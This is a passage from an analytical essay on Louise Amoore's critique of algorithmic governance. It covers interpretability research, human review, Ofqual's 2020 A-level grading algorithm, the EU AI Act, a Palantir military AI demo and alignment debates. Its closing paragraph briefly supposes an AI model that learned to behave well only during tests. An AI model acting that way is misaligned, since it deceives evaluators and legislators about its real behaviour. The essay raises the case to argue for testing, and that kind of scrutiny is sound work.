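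Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer some of the best evidence that single neurons mean something. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics that activate it look unrelated, but its effect is easy to describe. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

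These results count against Amoore's stronger claims. She wrote in the forum that communities of algorithmic practice "do not have special insight on the technical", but these researchers can predict what a neuron will do, switch it off and find out whether they were right. They disagree about how much of a network they can read, but none of them thinks it is entirely unreadable. Her preference for partial accounts looks better than her scepticism, because the research provides partial accounts. Cammarata's change of mind is also a reason for caution, since an explanation that convinced much of the field for years may have been wrong.

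It is also unknown how far the findings extend, since the experiments used language and image models rather than police or visa risk models. Another LessWrong author, testingthewaters (2026), notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether the methods work on companies' private models, but expects that some of them will.

Better explanations would still help people whom a model has scored. Suppose an analyst found that a neuron responding to the words "police terror" on a placard had raised a protester's score. The analyst could switch off the neuron and see whether the score fell below the threshold. A lawyer could then argue that the police had penalised a lawful opinion, which is much harder to argue with only an unexplained score of 0.67.

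The explanation wouldn't settle whether the police may use placards as evidence or where the threshold should be. It also usually comes too late for a student whom officers have already kept off the bus. Agencies can keep even simple systems secret, as the Home Office did with the weighting in its visa streaming tool.

### The human in the loop

Even if nobody can fully explain a model, an agency can require a person to review its output. Amoore told Woznicki that people debating this safeguard should ask "Who is this human?" and how working with algorithms changes that person.

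She answers the first by citing the feminist historian of science Donna Haraway, who pointed out that "the human" in such phrases has usually meant a tiny fraction of humanity, mostly white men. In a visa office, for example, the human in the loop is an official and never the applicant, so the review stays inside the institution whose judgement the applicant disputes. An independent appeal would answer much of this objection, but it would leave the model unchanged.

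Amoore's evidence on the second question comes from her interviews with surgeons who were learning to operate with robots. They kept saying "we", and when she asked whether they meant the surgical team, they said yes, "and the robot". The robot's wrist turns further than a human's, so they could reach parts of a patient that they couldn't reach before. One experienced surgeon told her that removing tumours with the robot had changed her sense of the limits of her own agency. Amoore told Johns that border guards who use risk scores and radiologists who use image recognition also come to understand their work differently.

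The interviews show that a tool can change how skilled people experience their work, but not that surgeons have become worse at noticing a machine's mistakes or feel less responsible for the patient. A robot that carries out a surgeon's hand movements is also quite different from a score that recommends a refusal. The visa tool is better evidence of how scores affect officials. An official still handled each application, but one manager recalled that the colour rating had largely decided the outcome.

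Amoore's other argument is about people who are not usually thought of as being in the loop. A police custody model that estimates whether someone will abscond has learned from tens or hundreds of thousands of past decisions and their outcomes. She says that such systems have humans in them "all the way down". The model's score partly repeats what other officers did, though an officer who checks it may think of it as a second opinion. If those other officers had usually kept a certain kind of suspect in custody, there would be few records of how such suspects behave on release. The officer's agreement with the model would then be weak evidence that either of them is right.

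An agency could make review more independent by having officers record a decision before they see the score. It could also release some borderline suspects to see what they do, though that is risky. The model would still reflect past decisions, but the agency would know more about how far to trust it.

Amoore accepts that judges and border guards are fallible, and she isn't nostalgic for decisions without machines. She asked Woznicki what we value about a human decision. Her answer is that people can acknowledge that they are deciding without certainty, which leaves room for a different decision later. A "decision support" tool makes a hard political choice look like a question with a best answer. The argument is attractive, but it idealises human judgement. Many officials decide with great confidence and never reconsider, and a score with a realistic margin of error might make some of them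 less sure of themselves.

### Who answers for the harm

Amoore told Johns that noticing all these people should give us more points at which to think about human responsibility. Gilbert worried in the forum that attention to the partial and opaque character of algorithms could do the opposite, writing that it "seems to shy away from holding to account the effects of algorithms". She thought the danger was greatest with military uses. Pointing out that algorithms are complex and exceed their designers' intentions doesn't stop armed forces from investing in AI, and may lead them to invest more, because they hope to gain unpredictable capabilities and fear that their rivals will get them first.

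Amoore called this a fundamental question, and replied that partial accounts give people more places to demand answers. She argued that blaming one clear agent can even help a harmful technique spread, and gave Maven and Dex-Net as her example. This answers part of the objection, because an inquiry that looked only at the officer who made the stop would miss the supplier, the labelled data and the threshold. But a longer list of contributors doesn't establish which of them has to pay compensation or stop what they are doing, and each can blame the others. Amoore also has no reply to Gilbert's point that complexity attracts military money.

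Pip Thornton objected that responsibility lies with the technology companies that own these systems and profit from them. She wrote that if the algorithm has no single author, capital has taken the author's place. Amoore agreed that she doesn't treat big technology companies as primarily accountable. She thinks the problem is "somewhat more serious" than their power, because ways of recognising people spread between companies and governments. When Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software, she first asked which other forms of recognition would grow behind the appearance of accountability.

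That is a sensible question, and a police force can buy from another supplier. But this is a reason to look beyond one company, and Thornton could accept it and still claim that companies should come first. Amoore's own proposal also depends on companies more than she admits. To reconstruct the rejected alternatives behind a score, investigators need the model, the training records and the history of the threshold. Suppliers and the agencies that buy from them hold most of this material, so the quality of a partial account is limited by how much power somebody has to make them hand it over.

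## Refusal, regulation and AI alignment

People who object to a system can also refuse it without waiting for anyone to explain or correct it. Amoore described one such refusal as a turning point. In August 2020, students in England protested against an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, which decide most university places. The government gave way four days after the results came out.

### How the grading algorithm worked

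The government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students within the school. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the grades to be generous, and they were. According to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), using them unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a "good day". Some schools were also much more generous than others, so Ofqual's *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) argued that using teachers' grades alone would have been unfair, because students from different schools compete for the same university places.

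So Ofqual kept the rankings but mostly replaced the grades with ones calculated from each school's past results. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives the example of a school where 89 students had taken a subject over three years and 42.7% had got a B or higher. The model adjusted this figure for changes in the intake, using GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. Given their GCSE results and the national pattern, 38.3% of the earlier students should have got a B or higher, compared with 43.7% of the current ones. The model added the difference to the school's record:

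42.7% + (43.7% − 38.3%) = 48.1%

Ofqual reduced the adjustment slightly if some students had no GCSE record. In a class of 31, about 15 would get a B or higher, and the teachers' ranking determined which 15. If the teachers had given 20 students at least a B, the five lowest-ranked of them would drop to a C, however good their work was.

Amoore told Johns that students could only get marks their school had achieved before, which is nearly right. If the school had never had an A*, the same calculation would have predicted A* grades for 1.3% of the new class, or 0.4 of a student. A stronger intake could add a top grade, but would rarely do so in one class.

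The process lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades, or about 281,000, from what teachers had submitted. It raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. When Ofqual tested the method on 2019 data, it was accurate to within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects, but even a one-grade error can lose a student a university place.

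The model worked badly for small classes, so Ofqual relied more on teachers there. It measured class size with an average of this year's entries, *n*, and past entries, *m*, that stays close to the smaller number:

H = 1 / (0.5/n + 0.5/m)

If H was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model set the grades. In between, the weight on teachers' grades fell steadily from 100% to zero as H rose. With 6 entries this year and 12 in the past, H would be 8 and the teachers' grades would count for 70%.

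Amoore told Johns that teachers' grades applied to groups of fewer than 20. Ofqual had considered an upper limit of 20 but chose 15, and teachers' grades counted in full only for groups of fewer than 5. But she was right about who benefited. The share of grades at A or above rose from 43.9% to 48.6% at independent schools, but only from 20.5% to 20.8% at sixth-form and further education colleges. In Latin, where 72% of schools had small groups, the share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with 0.2 points in maths.

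Ofqual nevertheless found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. It had checked whether the relationship between students' backgrounds and their grades was similar to that in 2018 and 2019, so any existing gap counted as normal. This case supports Amoore's doubts about audits better than some of her own examples do, because Ofqual could carry out its check correctly and still leave an excellent student at a weak school with little chance of the grade she might have earned.

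### What the students rejected

On 17 August, the government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* admitted that the system had produced "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor acknowledged the distress of students who had received results for exams they never took. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding GCSE AS A level EPQ AEA summer 2020* (2020) confirmed that students would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. In a committee hearing transcribed by UK Parliament, the chair suggested to Taylor that Ofqual still seemed to think the algorithm was fair and to blame the public for not accepting it.

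Amoore's Guardian essay appeared two days after the withdrawal. In Dwyer and O'Grady's forum, she cited the essay when describing a kind of resistance that locates the harm "in the inference of futures that deny personhood and potentiality". She told Johns that the students "were not saying, fix this algorithm, make it fairer", but were objecting to someone claiming to know what they would achieve from what other people had achieved. Benjamin's *#FuckTheAlgorithm* (2022) also treats the protesters' chant as political resistance that changed how people imagine algorithms.

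But the teachers' grades were also predictions, because Ofqual had asked for the grade each student would most likely have achieved. Students who welcomed the change were still accepting a forecast, though from somebody who had taught them. The protests are good evidence that people resent being judged on strangers' results, but weaker evidence that they reject prediction. Ofqual offered exams in the autumn, which required no forecast, but they came too late for most students who wanted to start university that year.

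Amoore told Johns that Ofqual's algorithm was an old-fashioned one based on rules, "not a machine learning algorithm", so teachers and computer scientists could partly work out how it discriminated. Ofqual had also published more than 300 pages about it. Transparency therefore helped the most successful refusal she describes, which would be harder to repeat against a neural network or against the visa tool whose weighting the Home Office kept secret.

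The students also had much more influence over ministers than people who are refused visas. Hundreds of thousands of families saw the grades on the same morning, and many of them could vote, while people refused visas usually find out separately and often abroad. Amoore's first thought was that many groups had suffered from algorithmic systems for a very long time before one affected A-level candidates.

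Scrapping the algorithm also had drawbacks. After the change, at least 37.7% of A-level grades were A or above, up from 25.2% in 2019. Students with strict teachers lost ground to students with generous ones, as Ofqual had warned. A teacher's prejudice against a student could affect the new grade, though the algorithm would not have prevented this, because it relied on the same teachers' rankings. Ministers had a choice between two flawed predictions, and there was a reasonable case for each.

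### The unattributable and the missing programme

In the forum, Emily Gilbert asked Amoore whether attention to the ways algorithms exceed their design might limit "our ability to think of refusal beyond the algorithm itself". Amoore replied that she is asked about resistance more often than anything else. She had deliberately left a programme of action out of the book, and told Johns she hoped readers would find their own uses for its ideas. She was pleased that artists had written to her about works they were making to show how fragile an algorithm's output is.

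Amoore comes closest to an answer with "the unattributable", a term for whatever no collection of attributes can capture about a person or group, including what they have not yet done. For example, a student might have worked hard from March to June and done better than anyone before her at her school, which no record of past results could have shown. Amoore wants people to "amplify the unattributable" each time an algorithm produces a score.

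Till Straube described the unattributable as a position outside the algorithm from which to make political claims. Amoore insists that nobody is outside the algorithm, because everyone's data help to form it, so it's not obvious where somebody could make such claims from. The idea makes more sense as a reminder that a score always leaves something out. In *A world model*, Amoore and colleagues stretch the term further by connecting it with the failures of AI models, such as their problems with unfamiliar data. These failures may show that a model hasn't closed off every alternative, but they could also cause it to reject somebody wrongly.

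The unattributable gives institutions a reason to accept late evidence, hear appeals and let people try again. It doesn't help an admissions officer with 100 places choose between 200 qualified applicants. Amoore can fairly answer that a critic may identify a harm without knowing how to fix it. But people whose remedies she calls insufficient can reasonably ask what would be sufficient, and she has no general answer.

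### The EU AI Act

Governments can also regulate such systems. The most ambitious attempt is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, a year after *Cloud Ethics* came out, so applying the book's arguments to the Act takes some inference.

Amoore's own comments on regulation are more general. She complained to Johns that the British government and research councils expect engineers to build the models and humanities scholars to write the rules afterwards. She thinks the question of how machines perceive people and make meaning belongs to the humanities from the start. Johns added, and Amoore agreed, that a legal victory can make it seem that justice is done, when political movements have had to try again and again.

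The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, policing and migration. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to cause discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. They must give the organisations that use a system enough information to interpret its output. They must also design it so that people can oversee and override it, and stay aware that they may trust it too much. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

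Amoore's criticisms apply to some of these duties better than others. Cleaner data would not settle what a model should weigh, and the human in the loop would usually still work for the institution that made the decision. But the drafters anticipated part of her argument when they required overseers to be aware of their tendency to defer to machines. The right to an explanation also resembles the partial accounts she recommends, because an organisation can explain the main elements of a decision without accounting for every weight in the model.

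Her objection that technical remedies take a system's purpose for granted is a fair criticism of most of the Act, but not all of it. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Its preamble states that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, which is very close to Amoore's argument about foreclosure. The ban is refusal by legislation, and it protects people who could never organise a large street protest. However, the word "solely" leaves a large gap, because police may still use such a prediction to support an assessment based on facts about a crime.

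The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for uses such as education, policing and migration.

The EU AI Act would probably not have covered the A-level algorithm, a formula that lowered 281,000 grades, even if Britain had still been in the EU. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and excludes those that only follow rules written by people. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, which include Amoore's most alarming example of generative AI.

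### Three courses of action

That example comes from *A world model*, in which Amoore and colleagues ask what kinds of value and government the technical design of generative AI models makes possible. Public debate, by contrast, mostly concerns harmful outputs, such as toxic text or invented facts, and how to limit them by appealing to existing human values.

They begin with the difference between two kinds of model. A classifier estimates the probability of a label given an input, such as whether an image shows a military vehicle. A generative model estimates how the data as a whole are distributed, and draws new examples from that estimate. In a language model, the probability of a whole text is a product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

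P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model can write a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data, and nobody has to list the possible answers beforehand.

Amoore and her colleagues' main example is a demonstration video by Palantir, an American software company that sells to armed forces. In the video, the system detects unusual military activity in Eastern Europe, and an operator asks the language model for three courses of action to target the enemy equipment. The options are an air strike, long-range artillery or a tactical team. They argue that reducing many probabilities to three options "radically forecloses" other decisions, such as de-escalating or reviewing the evidence.

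Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives the three attacks probabilities of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15, a review of the evidence 0.06 and de-escalation 0.04. A system that lists only the three likeliest options will never show the commander the review or de-escalation, even though the model represents both. Engineers could make it list all five, but their order would still depend on the military doctrine and other text used in training.

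A weakness of the example is that the operator asked for ways to *target* the equipment. A human staff officer given the same order would probably also have suggested three attacks. Much of the narrowing happened in the request, before the model calculated anything, and an army could change its standard requests more easily than a model's distribution.

Developers pre-train a language model by having it predict the next word in an enormous quantity of unlabelled text, which sets the model's weights. They then fine-tune it by adjusting those weights with a smaller set of examples for a particular job. In "zero-shot" use, the model gets no examples of the job, only a description of it in a prompt. Amoore and her colleagues call the political counterpart "zero shot politics", a way of governing that is supposed to handle situations nobody has met before. They mention a British government trial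 in which a language model would draft answers to parliamentary questions. They say that if ministers use such a model when deciding whether to close a hospital, it will already have shaped the space in which the ministers decide.

This makes audits harder. If an agency fine-tunes a model on past immigration cases, critics can look for discrimination in those cases, but there is no dataset for that task to inspect if an official instead tells a general model to assess an application. Auditors could still submit pairs of applications that differ only in nationality and compare the answers.

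The paper also argues that removing nationality from the data would not stop a model from using it. It cites an example in which GPT-3 was told that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian, then correctly completed a sentence about Marie Curie with "Polish". Amoore and her colleagues say that nobody had explicitly trained the model to know this. But Curie's nationality almost certainly appeared many times in GPT-3's training data, and the examples only indicated that the user wanted a nationality. Their conclusion is still plausible, because transcripts of asylum interviews contain plenty of clues to where a person comes from.

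### Where alignment differs

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the intentions or values that people want them to have. Alignment researchers share some of Amoore's doubts about guardrails. *A world model* quotes OpenAI's admission, in its technical report on GPT-4, that the model's potential to produce harmful content would "remain latent" despite its safety measures. Amoore and her colleagues think this shows the limits of controlling outputs, while alignment researchers see it as a reason to find better methods of training and testing.

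Even with better methods, somebody would still have to define each failure and decide how to measure it. That is fairly easy for deception, which hardly anyone wants from a model, and much harder for whether a commander should see an option to de-escalate. Amoore's main doubt would remain even if the tests were perfect, because knowing how a model behaves doesn't settle what a government should use it for.

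The two approaches conflict more directly over whether to stop development. *A world model* calls proposals for a pause or moratorium "manifestly insufficient", because they treat the model as an external object to control or prohibit, although the model's way of governing could outlast any particular technology. It also accuses leading developers of shifting attention from their present responsibilities to "projections of future harms". This criticism concerns who takes responsibility now, not how likely those harms are, so it does not commit Amoore to a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. Her objection also does less damage to the case for a pause than it seems to, because a pause could give people who fear losing control of a powerful model time to make it safe, even if it did not change how governments think.

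Amoore believes that models change what people regard as normal or desirable. If so, aligning models with existing human values means aligning them with values they are helping to change. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind considered a related problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), arguing that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements. His proposal makes the choice of values an explicitly political question, but people may still form their views with help from the same systems.

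But the approaches often address different problems. Suppose Palantir's model were perfectly aligned with its operator. It would offer the three attacks he asked for, hide nothing from him and stop when told to. Amoore could still ask whether an army should choose targets this way, and who decided that it should. Now suppose a parliament had debated the system at length and approved it, but the model had learned to behave well only during tests. Amoore's questions would not reveal this, and the parliament would need people who know how to test for it.
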